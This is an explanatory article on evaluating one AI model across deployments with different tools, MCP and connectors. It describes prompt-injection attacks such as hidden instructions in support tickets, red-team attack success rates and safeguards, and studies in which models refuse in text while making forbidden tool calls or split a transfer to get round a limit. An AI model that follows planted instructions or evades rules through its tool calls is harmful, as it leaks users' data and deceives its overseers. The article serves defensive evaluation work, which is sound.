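# Evaluating one AI model across deployments with different tools

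## What tools add to a model, and how they are connected

A large language model takes in text and produces text. The same model is often used in several products at once, such as a chat window, an office assistant that reads and sends email, and a programming aid that runs commands on a developer's computer. Its weights, the numbers set during training, can be identical in all of them, but the products differ in what they can do and who can influence them because each connects the model to different tools. A tool is a function that software outside the model carries out on request, such as querying a database or sending a message. Evaluating one model across deployments means testing it with each deployment's tools and judging the whole system as well as the model.

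### How a tool call works

A model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The model writes a request, and other software acts on it. This software, called the harness, passes the model instructions, runs its tool calls, and applies approvals and limits. When a coding product shows its user the question "Allow this command?", the question comes from the harness.

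1. The harness sends the model the user's message along with definitions of the available tools. In an example from Anthropic's *Define tools*, the definition holds a name (`get_weather`), a sentence on what the tool does, and a schema that requires a location and allows a choice of temperature unit. The provider's software turns the definitions into text and puts them in the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads ahead of the conversation.
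2. The model answers in ordinary prose or writes a call. A call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, for instance `get_weather` with the location "Paris". Nothing outside the model has changed at this point.
3. The harness picks out the call, checks it against whatever rules its builders have set, and runs the corresponding code.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The model reads "15 degrees" as more text, then writes either a final answer or the next call.

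An agent is a model run in this loop, so that it can call tools, see the results and decide what to do next. If a user asks it to arrange a meeting with the auditors, it might search the calendar, look through old emails for their addresses and send an invitation, all without further input from the user.

The model sees a tool's definition and its results but never the code behind it. If a tool is described as saving a draft but its code sends the message, the description gives the model no reason to hold back, and attackers who write tools can exploit this. The model may also start with only some of the available tools in view, because definitions take up room in its context, the text it can take into account at one time. OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends starting each turn with fewer than 20 functions and letting the model search for the rest.

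Who runs the tool also matters. If the customer's own application runs it, every call passes through that application, which can refuse it. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers. One request can then trigger several searches before the application receives anything, so an approval step in the application can't stop them.

### The Model Context Protocol

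Programmers can write each tool by hand for a single application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, lets applications connect models to outside tools and data. For example, a weather service that supports MCP can serve any application that also supports it. Monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits had passed 400 million by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

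The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three roles: host, server and client. The host is the AI application that a person uses. A server is a program that offers tools to a model, either from the same computer or across the internet. The host creates a separate client to maintain its connection to each server. In an example from the MCP documentation, the code editor Visual Studio Code is the host, and it creates one client for the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another for a server that handles local files. The host then fetches each server's list of tools, merges the lists into one registry for the model, and routes every call to the server that offers the tool. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 20 types of attack on this arrangement into those on the server's side, the host's side and the user's side.

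Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and enforces consent and security policy, so it performs many of the harness's functions. But the model reads the results from all the servers in one context, so the separation does not extend to it. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) points out that a compromised server can plant instructions in its output that carry over into calls to uncompromised servers.

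The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but each application's developers decide whether and how to ask for approval. A server's list of tools can also change, so a tester who records the list in March may find a different one in June.

### Connectors and permissions

A connector is a packaged link, often an MCP server, between an AI product and an outside service. Anthropic offers connectors to Slack, where Claude can send messages, and to Google Drive, where it can search files. OpenAI calls the ChatGPT equivalent an app.

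Most connectors get their access through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another on a person's behalf without learning the password. When a client first contacts a protected server, the server's reply should list the required permission scopes, which are the rights the connector holds in the outside service, such as reading mail or deleting files. The user signs in and consents, an authorization server issues an access token that carries those scopes, and the client attaches the token to every later request. If a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the server rejects it and identifies the missing scope, and the client can then request a token that includes it. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to request only the scopes they need. It also makes authorization optional, and according to Dhamsania, the first version of the protocol had no authorization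 framework.

The token only partly determines what a connector can access. Claude ordinarily has the same permissions as the person who connected the service, so it can't open a folder that person can't open. Anthropic notes an exception for custom connectors with a shared credential, which can access whatever that credential allows, regardless of who is using Claude. On business plans, an owner can restrict Claude further by setting each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked". For example, an owner could let Claude search and summarise email but not send it.

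According to OpenAI, app permissions in ChatGPT only change when ChatGPT asks before using access that the app already has. To remove that access, someone has to disconnect or disable the app. An evaluator who finds "always ask" switched on therefore knows something about the prompts a user will see, but not which files ChatGPT can reach through the app.

### Three ways in which tools change risk

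Tools let a model do things it could otherwise only describe, such as sending an email. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) observes that people can filter or ignore harmful text, but a forbidden tool call may have irreversible consequences the moment it executes. Harm can occur without an attacker. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* covers a setting that opens all MCP tools for reading and writing, and it warns of the model's own mistakes on write actions as well as prompt injection. Even a tool that only reads can have outside effects. A web search sends the query to whoever runs the search service, so a query that contains a secret reveals it to them. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* includes this case in its audit advice.

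Tools also let in content written by strangers. In a plain chat, a stranger's words reach the model only if the user pastes them in. A tool that opens emails, web pages or calendar invitations routinely adds such content to the same context as the user's instructions. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) state that language models cannot reliably tell the two apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, to make the agent act for someone other than its user.

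PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in selling protection, describes a hypothetical attack that uses ordinary tools. A company lets its assistant read an internal wiki and read and answer customer support tickets. A customer files a ticket with hidden instructions, and the assistant looks up a confidential wiki article and posts it in the reply. The attack needs both connectors, because the wiki connector can't send anything out and the support connector can't read the wiki. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. Researchers have demonstrated an attack of the same kind with a malicious calendar entry, an MCP server for the calendar and a tool that runs code.

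Third, tools can change the model's own behaviour. Developers train and test refusals mostly on text, and a refusal in text does not always extend to the tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira report that one model, when asked for patient data, cited data protection rules in its reply while calling the tools to query and export that data. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared how five open models handled harmful requests in chat and in matched versions with tools. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10 to 52 percent led to unsafe calls in the matched version, depending on the model. The matched versions also named particular tools, so the wording may account for part of the gap.

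These changes can occur separately, and they need different remedies. A tool that issues refunds of a fixed amount adds an effect but lets in almost no outside text. A tool that reads web pages lets in a lot of outside text but has little effect of its own. Narrower permissions limit the damage the refund tool can do, but they don't stop a sentence planted in a web page from distorting the model's answer.

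### One model in four deployments

Suppose that a company of a few hundred people uses a single version of one model in four places.

Deployment A is a chat window without tools, which employees use to draft letters and ask questions. The worst outcomes require a person to act on what the model writes. For example, an engineer might rely on a wrong figure for the load on a beam, or an employee with a grudge might follow working instructions for an attack.

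Deployment B adds one tool, which can search and read company files but cannot change them or contact anyone. The worst plausible outcome is that employees see confidential information they shouldn't. If the search runs on a shared credential, an employee may ask an innocent question and get back colleagues' salaries or the terms of an unannounced merger. A false passage in a supplier's document could also mislead anyone who asks about that supplier. An outsider is unlikely to get the files out as long as the search service runs inside the company.

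Deployment C is an office assistant with email, files and web browsing. It reaches these through connectors, some of which come from outside suppliers. A stranger can write to the model by sending an email, and the assistant can read private documents and send messages. The worst plausible outcome is that a single email from an attacker makes it collect the company's contracts and forward them to the attacker from an employee's address, after which the company can't recall them.

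Deployment D is a coding agent with a command line on a developer's computer. The command line acts as a very large set of tools because it can start nearly any program that the developer's account may run. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data. D could also do worse harm. It might delete a production database by mistake, or follow a hidden instruction in a downloaded package and put a back door into software that the company ships, which would harm its customers too.

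Deployment C can also supply examples for the remaining terms an evaluator needs.

| Term | Meaning | Example from deployment C |
|---|---|---|
| Tool surface | All the tools a model can call in one deployment, with their descriptions, permissions and the data they reach | The email, file and browsing tools, plus the mailboxes and folders behind them |
| Configuration | One exact state of a deployment: model version, harness, tool surface, permissions and safeguards | The assistant as it stood on 1 March; dropping the approval step for outgoing mail creates a new configuration |
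| Safeguards | Protections outside the model, such as classifiers, approval prompts and blocked actions | A prompt that makes the employee confirm each outgoing email |
| Attack success rate | The share of attacks that succeed, counted per attempt or per scenario | Testers try 20 planted emails five times each; 12 of the 100 attempts work (12%), and they involve 8 of the 20 emails (40%) |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context | The argument that outside emails are very unlikely to get contracts forwarded, with the test results behind it |
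| Operating envelope | The stated limits on tools, permissions and data within which a safety case holds | Only the listed connectors, no right to delete, no payroll folder |
| Model developer | The company that trains the model | The AI laboratory |
| Integrator | Whoever combines model, harness and tools into a working system | The software firm that builds the assistant |
| Deployer | The organisation that puts the assembled system to use | The company whose staff work with it |

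### Evaluating a model and evaluating a system

An evaluation of a model measures how it responds to a set of inputs under conditions that the tester holds fixed, so that different models' scores can be compared. An evaluation of a system measures what can happen in one configuration, given what the harness blocks and the permissions rule out.

A benchmark that includes tools does not necessarily evaluate the whole system. Gupta and colleagues gave their models five tools in each subject area and a minimal harness without memory or planning. Cartagena and Teixeira used mock tools that returned all their data regardless of the query, and counted the calls a model attempted before any blocking took effect. This is sensible for comparing models, because the score does not depend on a particular company's access rules. The company running deployment C also needs to know which attempts would get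 through, and that number can differ widely from the number attempted. When Cartagena and Teixeira added rules that blocked forbidden calls, they detected no drop in how often the models attempted them, even though the blocking made the system safer.

Suppose the company tests deployment A with 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 990. None of those tests could have ended with a stolen contract, because A can't access contracts or send them. If the testers wrote every request as the user, none of the tests involved a third party's instructions either. The model refused in text, so the 990 refusals don't show what it would do if it could carry out the same request with a tool call. The ten failures are probably more informative about C than the refusals are, because C also produces text and an email connector doesn't make a harmful answer less likely.

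## How far one model's safety varies with its tools

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which describes how the company tested that model, also reports how often planted instructions took over another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, when it worked with different tools. Without safeguards, 0.45 percent of attempts succeeded when Mythos 5 was writing code, 0.82 percent when it was operating a desktop computer and 29.7 percent when it was using a web browser.

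### Prompt injection in three settings

Anthropic compared four models in the same three settings. In computer use, the model uses the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with "thinking" on, meaning the model wrote out its reasoning before acting.

| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Computer use, no safeguards | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
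|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |

The safeguards in the last column are the two parts of "auto mode". Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A classifier then checks the model's outgoing tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. Only one of 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 got past both, and none did against the other three models. Anthropic tested the probes alone in coding and computer use, and they were less effective. They cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03 to 2.09 percent in coding, but only from 7.14 to 5.11 percent in computer use.

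Cowork, the Anthropic product in which the browser tests ran, always uses the probes, so the rates measured without them don't apply to Cowork customers. They might apply to an integrator who connects one of these models to their own browser tool. VentureBeat noted in spring 2026 that Opus 4.8 lacked the product safeguards when a customer's software called it directly.

Anthropic did not run the three settings as one experiment, so the differences between them are hard to interpret. In coding, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier models, and Shade then made 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. In computer use, Shade also made 200 attempts per scenario, but there were only 14 scenarios and Shade could refine its attacks directly against them. In the browser, the attacks came from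 professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it). They had 10 attempts in each of 129 web environments, which Anthropic had selected so that the model always saw the attack. Part of the jump from 0.45 to 29.7 percent may therefore come from better attacks, but the results don't show how much.

Stronger attacks alone don't explain the higher browser rates, because they should have raised every model's rate by a similar factor. Mythos 5's browser rate was 66 times its coding rate, while the factor was about 7 for Opus 5, 4.5 for Opus 4.8 and 3 for Sonnet 5. The models also differed in their weakest setting, which was the browser for Mythos 5 and computer use for Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had similar coding rates, but their browser rates differed by a factor of eight. A tester therefore can't use a fixed correction to predict a model's rate in one setting from its rate in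 another, even among models from one developer.

According to VentureBeat, no attack on the older Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding tests that Anthropic published in February 2026, but in computer use a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Anyone who inferred from this that coding would also be much safer for Opus 4.8 would have been wrong, because that model's two rates were almost equal.

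The same setting can also make a model safer with one set of tools and less safe with another. Turning thinking on lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44 to 7.03 percent in coding, but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in the browser. A company that turned thinking on because of the coding results would have made its browser agent easier to hijack.

These tests concern attacks by outsiders, but Anthropic also measured how often the models refused harmful requests from their own users. The order of the models again depended on the tools. With the standard tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests most often (92 percent) and Opus 5 least often (89 percent). In computer use, Opus 5 refused most often (94 percent), while Sonnet 5 refused 85 percent of requests. This evidence is weaker because the coding results are close and the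 two sets of requests differ. The coding prompts included requests for malware, while the computer tasks included surveillance and spreading harmful content.

### The September 2026 results

Anthropic repeated the tests for the release of Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards against misuse. The table shows the results Anthropic published in September 2026, again with thinking on and without the probes. It includes a second coding test, in which Gray Swan used a stronger version of Shade that it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

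| Model | Coding | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable to attacks in coding, mainly because an older model, Opus 4.8, answered most of the requests. A classifier sends Opus 4.8 the requests that might help with cyberattacks. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95 percent of the requests that received a valid response, and attacks succeeded against 9.77 percent of those. None succeeded against the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In computer use, where the classifier redirected only 10 percent of requests, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded.

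A safeguard against misuse by the user thus made the system more vulnerable to attack by a third party, to a degree that depended on the kind of work. An evaluator who records "Fable 5.1" as the model in a coding agent has recorded the wrong model for most of these requests. The 369 requests that the classifier let through are weak evidence about Fable 5.1's own resistance, because they may have carried milder attacks. The second coding test gives better evidence, with no successful attacks in 2,826 direct answers, but the classifier filtered those requests too.

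The attack success rate against Opus 5 in coding rose from 0.56 percent in July to 2.68 percent in September, with the same number of scenarios and attempts. The September tests were the first to include the switch to Opus 4.8, which affected 57 percent of Opus 5's requests and probably accounts for much of the rise. The stronger attacker then succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts. Anthropic regards that result as a stress test rather than a forecast, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the target system so well, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Still, the July figure was not a lasting property of Opus 5.

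Based on the July browser result with safeguards, The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software fail in almost every case. The September test supports this for the browser, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded under auto mode in 110 environments, but not for coding. In coding, the stronger attacker still succeeded in 18.21 percent of attempts against Opus 5 and 12.80 percent against Fable 5.1 with the probes on. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate without the probes, but its rate with them was 15.76 percent, higher than Fable 5.1's, so the best choice of model depended on whether the probes were on.

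Gray Swan also found that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had in fact let the newest generation of models think, because a default setting had changed. For Opus 5 in computer use, the July table gave a rate of 0.39 percent without thinking. The corrected rate is 3.57 percent, about twenty times the 0.18 percent rate with thinking. Testers can miss a difference this large if they don't record such settings.

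Which settings are safest depends on the test as well as the model. On a Gray Swan benchmark that reuses attacks from public competitions, Fable 5.1 was weakest in computer use, with an attack success rate of 4.1 percent within 15 attempts, and did well in coding, at 0.3 percent. Against Shade, it did better in computer use than in coding.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November. The system card for 5.2 has a separate part on prompt injection in agents (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Because Opus 5's figures changed so much in two months, a company that deploys 5.2 shouldn't rely on the numbers for 5.1.

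### The same prompts with and without tools

Anthropic's tests change the tools, the attackers and the scenarios together, whereas a controlled experiment would change only the tools. Yu, Carroll and Bentley attempted this in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), using a simulated bank with no attacker and two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger payments to get around the limit.

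The researchers wrote 50 prompts of each of five types. Baseline prompts made a plain request. The others presented the transfer as an internal adjustment (ambiguity), required arithmetic (complexity), claimed administrative permission (authority) or described an emergency (utility). Each model answered every prompt three times, for a total of 1,500 runs across all models. It had no tools the first time, and the other two times it had one tool for making transfers and another for writing to a log. The bank let forbidden transfers go through in one of the runs with tools and blocked them in the other. The table shows how often each model broke the rules, in its advice when it had no tools and in its tool calls when it had them.

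| Type of prompt | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguity | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Complexity | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Utility | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, the prompt was a request to transfer $2,000, described as an internal correction. Without tools, the model refused and cited the limit. With tools and no blocking, it made two transfers of $1,000.

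Yu and colleagues' experiment does not fully support their conclusion that access to tools is a primary driver of unsafe behaviour. A model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so the researchers scored what the model wrote when it had no tools and what it did when it had them. Some of the difference between 0 and 85 percent may come from this change of measure. In a fairer control, the researchers would have asked the model without tools to write out the exact transfer it would make, and judged its answer by the same rule as the tool calls.

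Mistral broke the rules in up to 18 percent of its text answers, which also contradicts the paper's summary that both models complied perfectly in text. Its violation rate was the same with and without tools in two of the five categories, at 18 percent on emergency prompts and zero on baseline prompts. The researchers attribute most of the text violations to misreading the rules. Misreading could also explain some of the forbidden transfers, especially where the prompt required arithmetic.

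Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and the experiment covers only one task, so its percentages shouldn't serve as estimates for a current model. Still, Llama gave a compliant answer to every prompt in text but broke the rule on most of the plain requests once it had a tool, which shows that compliance in text can fail to carry over to tool calls.

### Attempted and completed violations

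A model attempts a violation when it issues a call that the rules forbid, and completes the violation when the call takes effect. Yu and colleagues measured the two separately by running each prompt with and without blocking. They report that on the complexity prompts, Llama attempted violations in 82 percent of cases and completed violations in 41 percent. They conclude that tests which count only outcomes understate the risk.

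The 41 percent may be an artefact of how the runs were counted. The design has 50 runs with blocking and 50 without, but the paper reports both the attempt rate and the completion rate out of 100. If Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 41 of the 50 runs in each condition, the attempt rate would be 82 percent and the completion rate 41 percent. In that case, every unblocked attempt would have succeeded, and the two rates would differ only because half the runs had blocking.

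The distinction is useful even if this example is doubtful. Suppose testers run deployment C, the office assistant, 200 times on inboxes with planted instructions. It tries to forward a contract in 24 runs. Employees reject 22 of the messages at the approval prompt and let two through by mistake, so the attempt rate is 12 percent and the completion rate is 1 percent. The completion rate describes the present risk, provided employees pay as much attention in daily work as they did in the test. The attempt rate is a better guide to what would happen if the company dropped the approval step.

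Testers should also record why an attempt failed. An approval prompt or a missing permission will stop the next model too if it stays in place, but if the assistant failed because it got the file name wrong, a more capable model may get it right.

Anthropic's browser figures also mix the two measures. A program in each environment checks whether the injection succeeded, but under auto mode the classifier may already have stopped the call. The zero for Opus 5 therefore shows that no attack succeeded with both protections running. The 3.70 percent rate without them is a better measure of how often Opus 5 follows a planted instruction.

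### Refusing in words while making the call

Comparing text runs with tool runs doesn't show what a model does when it can refuse and act in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira tested this in February 2026 on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They gave each model four or five mock tools in each of six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals, finance and employment. Each field had seven scenarios in which a user sought forbidden data. In five, the user tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In the other two, the user asked directly.

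The researchers scored each run twice. A run was safe in text if the final reply contained a refusal and none of the personal data they had planted. It was safe in its tool calls if the model attempted no forbidden call. A run that was safe in text but not in its tool calls counted as a "GAP". If the model made a forbidden call and the planted data appeared in its reply, the run counted as a "LEAK".

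All six models produced GAP cases. They produced 219 even when the system prompt told them to check authorization before calling any tool. The design included about 4,500 runs of the seven scenarios with that prompt, so roughly 5 percent were GAP cases if the count covers all those runs. A low GAP rate alone is weak evidence of safety, because a model that never refuses in text can't produce a GAP case. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore treat the rate of forbidden calls as the main measure of safety.

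The timing of the refusal affects how bad a GAP case is. The researchers scored only the final reply, after all the tool calls had ended, so a run could count as a GAP case even if the model looked up a patient's records and then declined to pass them on. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads data was forbidden. An evaluator may consider a lookup that stays inside the company a minor breach, but a later refusal can't undo an export to an outside address.

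The wording of the system prompt made a large difference. Cartagena and Teixeira tested the cautious prompt, a neutral one, and one that told the model to call tools proactively. The share of runs without a forbidden call varied across the three prompts by 21 percentage points for the most stable model and 57 for the most sensitive. Two deployments with the same model and tools can therefore differ widely in safety because an integrator added a few sentences to the system prompt of one of them.

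Half the prompts in these runs named no tool. They stated only a goal, such as gathering everything on the patients in a particular trial, and left the model to choose how to do it. Cartagena and Teixeira also cite an earlier test by Kumar and colleagues, in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the model had refused in chat. However, people had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the browser was not the only change.

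### Attacks that do not carry over

Tools may not always make a model easier to misuse. Wicaksono, Wu, Patel and colleagues found mixed results in a different paper whose title also begins *Mind the Gap*. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, first alone and then as agents. Their software, AgentSeer, breaks an agent's run into a graph of its actions and the components involved, so that testers can attack the model at a particular step and see which steps are weakest. They took the harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection.

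Jailbreaks succeeded 39 percent of the time against GPT-OSS-20B alone and 50 percent against Gemini alone. The researchers then inserted prompts that had worked into the agents as messages from a person. These prompts succeeded 57 percent of the time against the GPT-OSS-20B agent and 28 percent against the Gemini agent. Many of them had stopped working, and GPT-OSS-20B, which had looked safer than Gemini, was now easier to attack with them.

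Attacks that the researchers adapted to the agent's situation succeeded more often, and achieved some harmful goals that attacks on the model alone had not. Success rates were 24 to 60 percent higher when the agent was calling tools. The riskiest tools were those that hand a task to another agent. Testing the model alone can therefore produce false alarms about a deployment and miss attacks that work only there.

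The researchers used the same graphs to rewrite the agents' prompts. This cut the average success rate of direct attacks across actions from 45.3 to 8.2 percent on GPT-OSS-20B and from 16.7 to 6.4 percent on Gemini. Both models are small or old by late 2026, so the effects may differ in size on current models. The reversal between the two models is another reason to repeat tests inside the agent.

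### What other developers publish

Few developers give buyers enough information to make such comparisons. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic had published attack success rates for several settings. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors and reported a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. Google described its Gemini 3 models as more resistant to prompt injection but gave no rate. Meta published results for LlamaFirewall, a set of separate protections that reduced attack success from 17.6 to 1.75 percent on a public benchmark. Those results measure the protections more than any model in a particular product.

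OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 included scores on two prompt injection tests, according to VentureBeat, but did not break them down by setting or show how the risk grew with repeated attempts.

OpenAI's connector score comes closest to deployment C. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, 3.7 percent succeeded, the same figure as for Opus 5 in the browser without safeguards. The two figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI used attacks it already knew, while Anthropic's red-teamers attacked through web pages, and neither company tested the other's setting. A buyer choosing between the two models for deployment C would need to run the same attacks against both, with the assistant's own connectors and permissions in place.

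## Listing what the assembled system can reach and do

Before a company can test deployment C with its own connectors and permissions, someone has to list them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends an inventory of every agent in trial or regular use, with its owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. An evaluator needs a more detailed list, because test results apply only to the exact configuration tested and the list will later define the operating envelope in the safety case.

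### Drawing up the inventory

1. Write down the agent's task and who owns the deployment. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The payee and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. A list of permissions alone wouldn't reveal the problem.
2. Export the tools from the running system, since design documents go out of date. Keep each description and its inputs word for word, because the model chooses tools by reading them.
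3. Find the credential behind each tool and the permission scopes it carries. Then sign in with that credential and see what opens. A scope called "read files" may cover one folder or the whole company.
4. Record which network addresses the system can contact, what it remembers between sessions, and which calls need a person's approval.
5. Name whoever can change each item.

For deployment C, the result might look like this.

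| Item | Example entry | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, plus the older model that answers some redirected requests | Model developer |
| Harness | Software version, system prompt, thinking switched on | Integrator |
| Tools | 14 tools from three MCP servers, with descriptions and inputs | Integrator and connector suppliers |
| Permission scopes | Email: read and send. Files: read only | Deployer's IT department |
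| Credentials | Each employee's own token, but one shared key for the contracts archive | Deployer's IT department |
| Reachable data | The employee's mailbox and folders, and every contract in the archive | Deployer's IT department |
| Network access | Any public website | Integrator |
| Memory | Notes on each employee's preferences, kept between sessions | Integrator |
| Approval rules | The employee confirms each outgoing email | Deployer, starting from the integrator's defaults |

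The last column shows which items can change without the deployer's knowledge. If the company runs the agent on its own machines, it controls the credentials and the agent's environment. If a provider runs the harness, the company still decides who may use the agent and which data the agent may access, according to OpenAI. Many systems combine the two arrangements. For example, a harness in the provider's data centre may call a connector inside the company's network, and the company remains responsible for that connector.

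A vendor can change even the approval rules. In 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An inventory made before that change may be wrong for a team that never touched the setting.

### Labelling the tools

The evaluator then asks whether each tool reads sensitive data, brings in untrusted content, changes something, or sends information out. Four of deployment C's tools might get these labels.

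| Tool | Reads sensitive data | Brings in untrusted content | Changes something | Sends information out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read files | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Open web page | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Send email | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Reading email gets two labels because a mailbox holds private messages and anyone can send messages to it. Opening a web page counts as sending information because the page's address, like a search query, can contain data such as a contract's price.

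Existing classifications capture only part of what a system can reach and do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published after a workshop with about 140 experts, gives two. One sorts tools by function into perception, reasoning and action. The other sorts systems by whether they have write access and whether they work in a trusted environment, so a research agent that only reads the open web is classed separately from a coding agent in a trusted repository. Neither separates sensitive data from other data. The first, for example, counts both a mailbox search and a web search as perception, although the mailbox search exposes secrets and the web search mainly lets in text from strangers.

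The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own labels, four optional hints that servers can attach to their tools. They cover whether a tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with outside entities. None of them marks sensitive data, though GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal on trust and sensitivity. If the hints are missing, the client should assume that the tool can make destructive changes and reach the outside world. MCP's maintainers warn that the hints, like any tool description, can be false.

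Evaluators should therefore base labels on what the tool does whenever they can find out. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) took a tool whose description said it writes text to a file, and added code that reported the size of the text to an outside address. The description still supports the label "changes something", but the tool also sends information out. Their automated analysis of the code found the network call. If a supplier keeps the code private, an evaluator can watch the tool's network traffic or answer "yes" to all four questions.

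### Tracing chains of calls

Adam and colleagues at Brown University also describe a leak in which every tool worked as intended. A developer asked an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one. The file contained a secret key for an online service. The developer later asked the agent to publish the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The agent copied the file with one tool and published the project, including the key, with another. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, without any attacker.

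A fixed rule for each tool can't separate this case from ordinary work, because the right decision about the second call depends on what the first one copied. Developers copy configuration files and publish projects all the time, so the agent needs both tools. If the file only contains a setting for error reports, the same two calls are harmless. Allowing every publish call would expose the key, but blocking them all would make the agent useless for this task.

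To compare protections, the researchers recorded sessions with and without the key and replayed them. Anthropic's sandbox applied one fixed policy to all the tools and allowed publication in both cases. Analysis of the tools' code stopped the leak, but only by blocking every shell command once the session contained the key. The researchers' own system combines that analysis with small sandboxes inside the tools, which get a new policy for each call, so it can hide the configuration file from the publishing tool and let the rest of the project through. The researchers assumed that something had already recognised the key as sensitive and written the right policy, which may be the hardest part in practice.

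An evaluator can use the labels to find chains like this. Tools that read sensitive data or bring in untrusted content are possible starting points, and tools that change something or send information out are possible ends. The tools don't need to be directly connected, because all their results end up in the same context. In deployment C, reading files can lead to sending email. It can also lead to opening a web page with a contract's text in the address, which the approval prompt for outgoing email would not stop.

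Chains can also run across sessions. The assistant might read a web page on Monday, save an instruction planted there to its memory as a preference, and act on it on Thursday in a session that never touches the web. For each chain, the evaluator should note the most serious effect the agent can complete before another person or system has to make a decision, which OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect. For example, requiring approval of a draft email limits what leaves the company, but the assistant has already read the private records by then.

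### Two quick screens

Tracing every chain takes time, and two rules of thumb help decide where to start. One is to look for the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and outward communication, which Willison described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The three can come from different suppliers or from a single server. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues filed by strangers, open private repositories and publish the contents of those repositories in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code).

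The trifecta only covers theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta allows an agent to switch to a different pair of properties during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

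The table applies both screens to the four deployments.

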